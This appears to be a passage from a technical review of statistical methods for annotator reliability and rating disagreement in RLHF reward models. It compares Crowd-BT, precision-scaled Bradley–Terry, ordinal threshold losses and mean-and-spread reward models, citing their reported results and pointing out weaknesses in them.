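Differences in taste are the strongest argument against down-weighting. In the earlier example, a consistent minority who preferred brevity received an estimated precision of 0.30. Under the information formula, their labels are 9% as informative as the majority's at a gap of zero, even though they repeat their own choices more often than the majority do.

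Weights based on self-consistency avoid this mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score that combines consistency over time with consistency under changes of framing and order. The minority in the example would score well. However, the data can't settle how to combine the components. Averaging them allows an annotator who fails one test to still score well, while taking the minimum doesn't.

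The case for down-weighting dissent is stronger when annotators are applying someone else's standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement from those who provide evidence about some other question. If the designers have written detailed instructions, even consistent departures from them are errors. Anthropic's early work, which the paper assigns to the evidence model, let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The company banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter on agreement, a decision that precision weights estimated from agreement would have undone.

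*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the choice of what the reward model should estimate as the main statistical problem. The model could estimate average utility, the utility of a subgroup or one person, or some robust combination, and the right weights differ for each.

Softened labels weight every annotator equally, but the trained policy may not preserve the split in their preferences. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the vote share implies a reward gap of 0.41. A policy that starts at 50:50 ends at 60:40 with β = 1, but produces A 98% of the time with β = 0.1. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a distribution over several reward functions, each with its own policy, so that a minority view can still be represented by one of the policies.

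## Does estimating annotator reliability improve the learned ranking?

Estimating each annotator's reliability has raised the accuracy of the learned ranking by 0.2 to 2 percentage points on real crowdsourced comparisons. The gains are much larger when researchers add simulated annotators who answer at random or in reverse. The evidence for language models is harder to interpret because most studies change several things at once.

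### Two models of an unreliable annotator

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, assumes that annotator a reports a Bradley–Terry preference with probability q_a and its reverse otherwise. With Λ again standing for the logistic function,

$$P(A \succ B) = q_a\,\Lambda(r_A - r_B) + (1-q_a)\,\Lambda(r_B - r_A)$$

In 2020, Tao Jin and colleagues instead multiplied the reward gap by the annotator's precision, as in the scaled Bradley–Terry model. They proposed versions with logistic and normal errors. Only their approach belongs to the location-scale family.

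The two models make different predictions for easy pairs. Suppose an annotator picks the better item 62% of the time when the gap is 1. The scaled model fits this with a precision of 0.5, and Crowd-BT fits it with a q of 0.765. At a gap of 4, the scaled model predicts 88% correct answers and Crowd-BT predicts 76%, because in Crowd-BT the annotator reverses answers at the same rate however obvious the choice is. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who misclick or don't read the items, while the scaled model suits people who have trouble seeing small differences, and a real crowd probably contains both.

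### Ranking faces and reading passages

Shejole and colleagues use the same model as Jin's logistic version but fit it with an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first step gives each comparison a factor

$$\kappa = \frac{\tanh(\eta/2)}{2\eta}, \qquad \eta = s_a \times \text{reward gap}$$

which is ¼ when η is zero and falls to 0.12 when η is 4. With these factors fixed, the second step is the weighted least-squares problem mentioned earlier, which the algorithm solves by updating each annotator's competence, then all the rewards, and repeating. The competence update is

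$$s_a = \frac{\sum d}{2\sum \kappa\,d^2}$$

where d is the estimated reward of the item the annotator chose minus that of the other item, and the sums run over the annotator's comparisons. Suppose someone picks the better item in 7 of 10 pairs, each with a gap of 1. Starting from κ = ¼, the estimate is 0.80 after one round and 0.84 after two, and it settles at log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

Shejole and colleagues also add a prior that pulls competence estimates towards zero. With their default setting, it reduces the 0.85 in this example to 0.58, but with 100 comparisons and the same success rate, the estimate would be 0.81. For an annotator with few labels, this prior shrinks the estimate towards random guessing, whereas the random-effects models described earlier shrink it towards the average annotator.

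The experiments used two datasets with known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two people looked older, and the answers are the people's true ages. In the Passage dataset, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read, and the answers are the texts' standardised reading levels. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the estimated rewards put in the right order.

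| Method | FaceAge | Passage | Seconds to fit FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 |
| Jin and colleagues, normal errors | 79.17% | 69.30% | 41 |
| Jin and colleagues, logistic errors | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 |
| Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 |

The last two rows show almost equal accuracy, as expected from two ways of fitting the same model. The EM algorithm's clear advantage over the gradient method is speed.

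Modelling the annotators makes almost no difference on FaceAge. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test pairs with large age gaps. Each face also appears in about 55 comparisons, so individual errors tend to average out. The gain on Passage is larger, at 1.3 to 2 points. Crowd-BT does best there, which would make sense if many of the errors came from inattention. But the dataset has only 472 passages, and the study gives no margins of error for accuracy, so the order of the annotator models could be due to chance.

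### Spammers and sparse data

Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to FaceAge, up to 44% of all workers. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the share of spammers grew, plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy, while the precision models retained the most, followed by Crowd-BT.

Spammers who reverse their answers do more damage to pooled votes than spammers who choose at random. If 44% of workers choose at random, the better item's lead over 50% of the vote shrinks to 56% of its original size, and detecting it takes about three times as many comparisons. If the same 44% reverse their answers but are otherwise as precise as everyone else, the lead shrinks to 11% of its original size, and detecting it takes about 80 times as many. A model with signed precisions can ignore the random votes and flip the reversed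 ones.

The extra parameters can make the ranking worse when each worker supplies few labels. In simulations with 100 items and 500 workers, none of whom reversed their answers, plain Bradley–Terry ranked the items better than the annotator models when comparisons were scarce. The smallest dataset had 2,000 comparisons, or four per worker. With more data, the annotator models did better than Bradley–Terry.

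Human feedback datasets look favourable by this measure. MultiPref's annotators supplied 184 labels each on average, while workers made about 19 comparisons each in Passage and 61 in FaceAge. However, the methods above estimate a separate reward for each item from dozens of comparisons, whereas a typical response in a feedback dataset appears in one pair with a handful of labels. A reward model therefore has to predict the response's quality from its text, and errors in that prediction can make a good annotator look unreliable.

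### When the reward is a neural network

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, studied learned reward functions in simulated control tasks, such as making a robot arm push an object into a hole. Their method learns a neural reward together with one signed precision per annotator, which they call trust. They scale the trust values so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1. An additional weight in the loss reduces the influence of annotators whose trust is close to zero.

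Flipping the sign of every reward and every precision doesn't change the likelihood of the data, so training could learn the exact opposite of the intended reward. Hosseini and colleagues found that the result depends largely on the initial values. If all rewards start at zero and all annotators start with equal trust, the first training step is in effect a majority vote, and later steps reinforce its result. If the rewards start at large random values, annotators gain trust by agreeing with an arbitrary ranking.

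They tested this with four simulated annotators and 200 random seeds per condition. The table shows how often training found the correct direction.

| Annotators | Rewards start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators and initialisation at zero, training found the correct direction in about 99% of runs whenever reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. Large random initial values can be avoided, and ordinary network initialisation was usually small enough.

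The correct direction also led to better behaviour. In the pushing task, with one of four annotators reversed, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME, a method that filters suspicious labels, succeeded about half as often, and the same learning algorithm without trust values almost never succeeded. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead, all the methods learned something and the differences between them were smaller.

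A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable annotators, two random ones and one reversed one produced an average score of 533. Replacing the reversed annotator with a third random one lowered the score to 263. But an annotator who reverses answers only some of the time gets a trust value near zero, because their labels are neither consistently right nor consistently reversed.

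These experiments favour the precision model because the simulated annotators follow it exactly. A version with Crowd-BT's error model learned more slowly and reached a lower score in the walking task, but Crowd-BT performed best on the human judgements in Passage. Careless annotators are probably more common than annotators who reliably prefer the worse response, so the results with random annotators are the better guide to ordinary human feedback.

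Hosseini and colleagues prove that rewards and trust values are identified, up to a shared scale and sign, when common comparisons link the annotators. They acknowledge that this proof doesn't cover their control experiments, where annotators never judged the same pairs and the only link is that all the labels train the same network.

### Predicting precision from annotator profiles

Liu, Lu and Sun bring the precision model closest to language-model reward learning. In their model, introduced earlier, precision depends on facts about the annotator, x, and the reward is a weighted sum of features φ of the prompt and response:

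$$s(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma'\psi(x), \qquad r = \theta'\varphi$$

The weights θ and γ are unknown, while ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the profile. This design lets the model predict a precision for someone who has given few labels or none.

The algorithm updates θ and γ in turn. Let y be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise, let p be the predicted probability of that choice, and let z be the difference between the two responses' features. The updates are proportional to the averages of

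$$(y-p)\,s(x)\,z \quad\text{for } \theta, \qquad (y-p)\,(\theta'z)\,\psi(x) \quad\text{for } \gamma$$

A surprising label changes the reward more if the annotator has a high estimated precision. It changes the precision coefficients more if the reward gap is large, since a mistake on an easy pair is stronger evidence about the annotator's reliability. The researchers prove that, given a good starting point and a weak link between profiles and response features, the squared error has two parts. One comes from the search and shrinks by a constant factor with every round, and the other comes from sampling and shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

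They then derive confidence intervals. The information about θ is

$$\tilde I = I_{\theta\theta} - I_{\theta\gamma}\,I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,I_{\gamma\theta}$$

where the subtracted term is the information lost because the precisions are unknown. The 95% interval for a reward is

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\varphi'\,\tilde I^{-1}\varphi\,/\,n}$$

In simulations with three reward weights and two precision coefficients, the intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time for the parameters and 92–95% of the time for individual rewards.

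For a test with human feedback, Liu, Lu and Sun took the first turn of each PRISM conversation and turned the slider scores into 42,306 pairs, with the higher-scored response as the preferred one. The features were 2,048 numbers from OPT-1.3B, a small language model released in 2022. The profile had 38 features covering age, education, religion, location and familiarity with language models, among others. Some of the estimated effects on precision are:

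| Profile feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Aged 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Lives in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used one directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

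Each coefficient is a difference from a baseline group. The model fixes the unit by setting the coefficient of the first profile feature to 1. The paper doesn't name that feature, so readers can compare the coefficients but can't work out how much more precise one participant is than another.

### How far can the PRISM estimates be trusted?

The intervals are probably much too narrow. Their formula treats the 42,306 pairs as independent, but the pairs come from only 1,500 PRISM participants, about 28 each. Pairs from one prompt can even determine one another. If someone scored response A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows, yet the model counts it as new evidence.

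By a standard formula for clustered data, a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person would make the variance 1 + 27 × 0.1 = 3.7 times as large and the intervals almost twice as wide. The interval for fluent English would then include zero.

There may be problems besides clustering. A comparison with a reward gap of Δ carries at most Δ²/4 of information about a precision coefficient. If the typical gap were 1, the interval for "male" would have to extend at least 0.019 either side of the estimate, even if all 42,306 pairs came from men. The published interval extends 0.0035, which would require a typical gap above 5. The gaps in the paper's two worked examples are 0.02 and 1.55. The theory also assumes that the search has converged, but the researchers chose the number of training rounds by performance on held-out data.

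The coefficients are also hard to interpret. Differences in taste can look like noise, as shown earlier, so older participants may just have preferences closer to the average that the shared reward captures, or they may have asked different questions. Liu, Lu and Sun say that profiles are independent of prompts and responses in language-model applications, but PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. Participants whose questions have clearly better and worse answers will seem more precise unless the reward features capture the size of the difference.

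Reducing the scores to binary labels makes this worse, because a pair scored 51 and 50 counts the same as one scored 100 and 1. The size of the difference could have helped to distinguish a precise annotator from one who saw larger gaps, although differences in how people use the slider would have complicated the comparison.

### What does the best-of-N result test?

Liu, Lu and Sun used their confidence intervals to choose among 128 answers that a Mistral 7B model wrote to each of 805 prompts. They compared picking the answer with the highest estimated reward with picking the one with the highest lower confidence limit. They then scored the chosen answers with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B.

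| Answers to choose from | Highest lower limit | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 254.7 | 253.0 |
| 40 | 299.8 | 294.7 |
| 60 | 281.9 | 276.2 |
| 80 | 261.6 | 258.9 |
| 128 | 249.7 | 244.3 |

The cautious rule does better in every row, by 0.7% to 2.2%. The researchers also tried three variants that penalise unusual or short answers, and with those included, the cautious rule did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The 20 results overlap heavily because they use the same prompts and pool of answers, and the paper gives no standard errors.

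Both rules use the same rewards and the same estimated precisions, so comparing them tests the effect of caution about uncertainty, not the effect of the precision model. Testing the precision model would require training a second reward model on the same pairs with the precision fixed at 1. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports such a test.

Choosing from 128 answers gave a worse result than choosing from 20 under both rules, which suggests that the answers the reward model scored highest were often not the best. The choice of penalty affected the score far more than caution did. With 20 answers, one penalty on unusual answers raised the score from 253 to 387, while another lowered it to 233.

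A related experiment compared two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on the same 805 prompts. It counted a win only if the interval for the reward difference excluded zero. With ties counted as half, Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, so its wins exceeded its losses by six. The researchers present this as a demonstration, not a verdict on the models, but the intervals have a flaw. They add the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were independent. Both rewards use the same estimated weights, so some of the error cancels in the difference, and the correct variance is

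$$(\varphi_A - \varphi_B)'\,\tilde I^{-1}(\varphi_A - \varphi_B)\,/\,n$$

When two answers have similar features, this is much smaller than the sum. The best-of-N rule has a similar weakness, since its penalty includes uncertainty that all answers to a prompt share and that doesn't affect which one is best.

### Language models trained with annotator identities

Two recent methods estimate a reliability for each annotator and then train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Both model outright errors, as Crowd-BT does, but don't estimate a precision.

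Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give annotator a a probability η_a of reporting the right label. If the current language model assigns a probability p to the reported preference, the probability that the label is right is

$$w = \frac{\eta_a\,p}{\eta_a\,p + (1-\eta_a)(1-p)}$$

The method then trains on w as a soft label and sets η_a to the average w over annotator a's labels. If η_a is 0.8 and the model gives the label a probability of 0.9, w is 0.97. If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, w is 0.31, and training pushes the model towards the opposite preference.

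The researchers applied this to direct preference optimisation and three similar algorithms. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers, rose by up to 7.0 percentage points, and they also report clear gains on MultiPref. The rise in win rates is much larger than the gains on faces and passages. However, the method would reweight labels even if all annotators had the same η, because w also depends on the model's own prediction, so comparing it with the standard algorithms doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing who gave each label. Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a model that is still learning from the noisy labels won't meet that condition.

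The two-stage method of Huang and colleagues, which drops inferred ties and weights the other pairs by agreement, also outperformed standard baselines in their tests. It scores each annotator by averaging their probabilities of giving the correct label when the truth is A, B or a tie. The model assumes that an annotator has the same error rates on easy and hard pairs, so this score could unfairly penalise people who receive ambiguous pairs, although Huang and colleagues argue that it won't. Suppose two annotators both have a precision of 1, but one judges pairs with a gap of 0.5 and the other judges pairs with a gap of 2. They will choose the better response 62% and 88% of the time, respectively, so the first will seem less reliable. The tie category absorbs some of this difference. A precision model accounts for it directly if it estimates the gaps well.

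### Finer ratings reward better aggregation

The studies above mostly use binary choices, and the form of the label may limit how much any annotator model can help. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used answers from up to 20 workers to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19. One method averaged the available answers and pulled the result towards a typical distribution. The other, a neural network, received each worker's answer in a fixed position, so it could learn how that person tended to respond.

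With binary answers, the network needed about 17 workers to match the average of 18 workers. It needed about ten with five-point answers, or 44% fewer than 18, and 54% fewer with 11-point answers. When the target was the balance of positive and negative answers, which is closer to what a reward model learns, it needed 29% fewer workers with five-point answers and 36% fewer with 11-point answers.

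Kagrecha and colleagues attribute the pattern to information that averaging ignores. An average estimates the share of people who would answer 3 or less using only whether each person's answer was 3 or less. But a 2 from someone who is usually harsh suggests that most others would answer higher. A binary scale records little of this information, so a better method can recover little of it.

The network's training data also require ratings, which reduces the saving. In the researchers' example, averaging 20 five-point ratings for each of 10,000 questions takes 200,000 ratings. The network would need 14 ratings per question, plus 20 more for each of 1,000 training questions, for a total of 160,000, or 20% fewer.

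Besides severity and noise, the network can learn which workers usually hold similar opinions and count two such workers as less than two independent votes. A location-scale model with one shared quality per item can't do this. Every worker in the study answered every question, whereas most annotators in a feedback dataset see a small fraction of the items. Kagrecha and colleagues did not train a reward model. They assume that labels of equal quality would produce equally good reward models, however the labels were aggregated.

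## What do reward models gain from learned thresholds and predicted spread?

The reward model's loss can also use finer labels directly. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on seven-grade comparisons with an ordinal loss that learns its thresholds but gives every label the same noise level. Other researchers have trained models to predict from text how much judgements will vary.

### Thresholds instead of hand-picked margins

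Developers who want to use the strength of a preference usually adjust the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues compare their method with three such adjustments, where Δ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other.

| Adjustment | Loss | Values, from the strongest grade down |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $\log(1+e^{-(\Delta-m)})$ | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled loss | $m\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ | m = 3, 2, 1 |
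| Soft labels | $-p\log\Lambda(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\Lambda(-\Delta)$ | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Meta tried the margin for Llama 2, and the scaled loss comes from work on HelpSteer2. With either one, the loss always falls as the gap between the two rewards grows, so even a "slightly better" label keeps pushing them apart. Soft labels have a target gap, from 2.94 for the strongest grade to 0.62 for the weakest, but the developer set these targets by choosing the label probability p.

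The ordinal alternative is the graded-comparison model from earlier with logistic errors and σ fixed at 1. If the annotator chose the grade between thresholds θ_{k−1} and θ_k, the loss is

$$L = -\log\big[\Lambda(\theta_k-\Delta)-\Lambda(\theta_{k-1}-\Delta)\big]$$

For a grade with a threshold on each side, the ordinal loss is lowest when the reward gap is halfway between the thresholds. Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. If the model predicts a gap of 0, the label pushes the gap up with a gradient of size 0.44. If the model predicts a gap of 4, the label pushes the gap down with a gradient of size 0.89, because an annotator who saw such a large difference would have chosen a stronger grade. The scaled loss with a weight of 1 would still push the gap of 4 up slightly.

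Afsharrad and colleagues tested two versions of this loss. The symmetric version uses mirror-image thresholds for "A is better" and "B is better", so it learns only three, while the other version learns all six freely. They also tested an "all-threshold" loss, which adds up a separate logistic penalty for each threshold and doesn't define a probability for each grade.

To stop rewards and thresholds from growing together without limit, the researchers added λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Without this term, the outer thresholds kept growing throughout training. With λ = 1 they settled early, and with λ = 0.1 they moved in sudden jumps before settling. The rewards stabilised too, because they have to fit between the thresholds.

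The noise in such a model is fixed at 1, so smaller thresholds imply noisier grades. Because λ shrinks the thresholds, it also affects how noisy the annotators appear, and the researchers tuned it separately for each model and dataset.

### Mixed results on benchmarks

In their main experiments, Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table shows the accuracy they report on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another test of chat, mathematics, code and safety, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

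| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal, free thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% |

The symmetric version had the best averages, by 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points. It beat all three adjustments in seven of the 12 separate comparisons. Its largest win was 4.1 points, with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, and its largest loss was 3.9 points, with Zephyr trained on the same data. The other two ordinal methods did no better on average than the margin.

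Free thresholds perform surprisingly poorly. They can reproduce any symmetric solution and add only three parameters to a model with billions, so the two versions should perform almost identically. Yet their RewardBench scores differ by 7.9 points for Zephyr trained on HelpSteer3. A difference that large more likely reflects variation between training runs than symmetry in people's preferences, which is the researchers' explanation. Every experiment used a single random seed, so if runs do vary this much, an average advantage of one or two points is weak evidence for learned thresholds.

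The difference is larger when the comparison is with plain Bradley–Terry training, which ignores grades. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the number of wrongly ranked RewardBench pairs fell from 433 with the plain model to 282 with the ordinal model. Afsharrad and colleagues put more weight on the size of the errors. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the wrong response higher by 3.83 on average and by as much as 20. For the ordinal model, the average was 0.50 and no error exceeded 2.5.

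The fall in the size of errors depends on the unit of reward, unlike the fall in their number. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while the plain model trains for eight passes through the data with no comparable limit on its rewards. A fair comparison would divide each error by the same model's typical reward gap on correctly ranked pairs. If the plain model's gaps are large on correctly ranked pairs too, a developer could get the same benefit by raising the coefficient on the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

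The ordinal model can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one grade 72.5% of the time. On HelpSteer3, the figures were about 55% and 85%. The researchers also froze models trained with the three hand-made adjustments and fitted thresholds to them. On HelpSteer2, these models were exactly right for 11% to 16% of held-out pairs and within one grade for 37% to 49%.

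The way the researchers fitted the thresholds may explain that result, so it doesn't establish that thresholds and rewards have to be learned together. They used reward gaps on the models' own training pairs, where the models had already learned many of the labels. Thresholds that suit those gaps would be wrong for new pairs, which could be why two of the three frozen models did worse than the 14% accuracy of random guessing among seven grades. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs might have closed much of the difference.

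### What the noise tests cover

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels before training the symmetric model. In one test, they moved a share of the labels one grade up or down at random. In the other, they replaced labels with random grades.

| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, moved one grade | RewardBench, random grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
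| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one grade did no measurable harm. This is not very surprising, because a one-grade move never reverses a preference and at worst turns "slightly better" into a tie. The researchers call this noise systematic, but moves up and down were equally likely, so they tend to cancel out. The experiment did not test an annotator who always overstates preferences.

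When a quarter of the labels were random grades, about 11% of clear preferences were reversed and accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.9 points. The paper describes performance at this level of corruption as matching the clean baseline, but that is true only of RM-Bench (65.5% against 65.4%). Accuracy in the first column rose by 3.8 points when corruption went from 75% to 100%, which suggests how much results vary by chance.

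Both tests spread the noise evenly over the data, so they don't show what happens when some annotators or prompts are noisier than others. Neither test included a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same corrupted labels for comparison. Much of the robustness may therefore come from having thousands of pairs, and little of it from the thresholds.

### Predicting a mean and a spread

A model with a constant scale can't distinguish a pair of responses that everyone finds equal from one that splits people into opposing groups, because its best estimate of the reward gap is zero in both cases. Ordinary reward models often predict a large gap for the divisive pair. Zhang and colleagues trained one with squared error on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the average gap between its rewards for two responses. The gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a preference, 0.86 where they agreed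 on a tie, and 1.34 where they had strong preferences on both sides. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to favour one response in a disputed pair almost as strongly as it favours a response that annotators agree is better.

In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell made an earlier attempt to represent such disputes. Their reward model predicts a normal distribution for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They train it on binary preferences, using the comparison formula given above for responses with different spreads, so the data don't identify those spreads.

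Zhang and colleagues kept the normal distributions but trained on graded preferences. In their model, annotators declare a tie if the difference between the two impressions is below 0.5 in size, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference beyond that. The probability of each grade then follows from

$$P(\text{grade}\le k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_k-(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tau^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

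with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. This is a heteroscedastic ordered probit, in other words a location-scale ordinal model for graded comparisons, with a neural network predicting both location and scale from the text. The scale depends on the responses and not on who judged them, so the model can't give a careless annotator less weight. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted grades and the grades that the annotators gave.

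With fixed thresholds, the model can distinguish the two kinds of even split. If μ_A = μ_B and τ is 0.5, it predicts ties 68% of the time and significant preferences almost never. If τ is 3, it predicts ties 13% of the time and significant preferences 62% of the time, split equally between A and B.

The correlation ρ reflects people's tendency to judge similar responses similarly. For each training pair, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who declared a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant, so the model uses part of the annotators' judgements to explain those same judgements. With equal means, spreads of 1 and no correlation, the model predicts 28% ties. If half of the annotators declare a tie and the constant is 1, ρ is 0.5 and the prediction rises to 38% with no change in either σ. The predicted σ therefore doesn't have to account for all the agreement in the data, which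 makes it harder to interpret as the spread of judgements.

### How well do the models find divided pairs?

Zhang and colleagues trained each type of model from Llama 3 8B and tested it on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured how often it ranked a pair as the annotators did, and how well it identified divided pairs, where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. They measured identification by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher division score than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divided, which is 0.5 by chance. A Bradley–Terry model's division score is higher when its rewards for the two responses are closer.

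| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

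The Bradley–Terry models' AUROC is slightly below chance, so their reward gaps don't help predict whether people are divided. Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, with AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400. Predicting a spread from graded labels raises the AUROC to about 0.6 and leaves accuracy unchanged.

The 2023 loss gave much lower accuracy, barely above chance on MultiPref. Training difficulties are a likelier cause than lack of identification, which can't be the whole reason because multiplying all of a prompt's means and spreads by the same constant doesn't change which response ranks higher. A model that has ranked a pair wrongly can reduce its loss by raising the spread instead of correcting the means, and a larger spread then weakens the gradient that would correct them. Fang and colleagues note that another Gaussian reward model, published by Frick in 2025, performed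 about as well as Bradley–Terry. Zhang and colleagues added the grades and the correlation together, so their comparison doesn't show which one helped.

The classifier predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 for a single response. It measures division by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. For the divided response in the first example of uneven noise, with ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the product of the observed shares is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For the response that everyone rated near 3, it is 0. Unlike a normal distribution, this model can represent two opposed camps directly, which may be why it has the highest AUROC, but the test is too small to be sure. If divided pairs are as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, the test sets contain about 55 divided pairs for MultiPref and 75 for HelpSteer2, and each AUROC has a margin of error of 0.07 to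 0.08.

An AUROC of 0.615 is also modest in practice. If the scores of strongly divided pairs and other pairs follow normal distributions with the same variance, flagging the 10% of MultiPref pairs with the highest scores would catch fewer than a fifth of the strongly divided pairs. About 20% of the flagged pairs would be strongly divided, compared with 11% of all pairs. The score also combines the predicted spread with the gap between the means, using a weight tuned on 500 other pairs, so the AUROC doesn't measure the predicted spread alone.

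Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied with the request and others had refused, and another 8 were underspecified. The judge preferred compliance every time, and a model that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases. The examples suggest that predicted spread can help people find prompts worth reviewing. A random sample of 50 prompts would have shown how much it helps, since refusals and vague requests also occur among the other prompts.

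### A probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a whole distribution of ratings without needing any ratings as training data. The prompt asks the language model to score a response from 1 to 9, and the model's probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to sum to 1, become the distribution. Training maximises the probability that the chosen response would get the higher rating:

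$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_A(i)\sum_{j<i}p_B(j)$$

The final reward is the mean of the predicted ratings. The researchers trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 preference pairs. When they replaced this loss with Bradley–Terry in the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers also tried adding labels that mark each response as good, normal or bad and steer its probability towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. On a role-playing test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 65.4%, against 64.2% for a scaled Bradley–Terry loss with the same quality labels. After the researchers added general training data without quality labels, the scores were 70.2% and 67.9%, respectively.

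The loss gives little reason to expect a wide distribution, which the paper suggests signals uncertainty, or one with two peaks, which it suggests can represent disagreement between annotators. The paper proves that moving probability to a higher rating for the chosen response, or to a lower rating for the rejected one, never lowers the objective. With one label per pair, the ideal solution puts all of the chosen response's probability on 9 and all of the rejected response's on 1. Some spread will remain where the model can't predict the label, but that includes cases where the annotators all agreed for reasons the model hasn't learned.

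Conflicting labels alone don't determine which response is divisive. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B. The model can predict this perfectly by giving A a score of 5 with certainty and B an even chance of a 1 or a 9, which makes B the divisive response. Swapping the two distributions fits the labels equally well but makes A divisive. Normal distributions trained on binary preferences have the same problem. Quality labels help to anchor the distribution, but for general data they came mostly from GPT-4o.

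The researchers checked the model's confidence on RewardBench by comparing its predicted probabilities of good, normal and bad with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26.7 percentage points for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6 after training on preferences, and 5.2 with quality labels. A model can do well on this test by estimating how likely it is to be wrong about quality, even if it can't predict when people will disagree.

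### How much of the spread can text predict?

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained a small network to predict the variance of a text's ratings from the text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Some versions predicted the variance itself, and others predicted the full distribution of ratings and calculated the variance from that. The ratings were of offensive, hateful and toxic language, so the results may not carry over to ratings of helpfulness.

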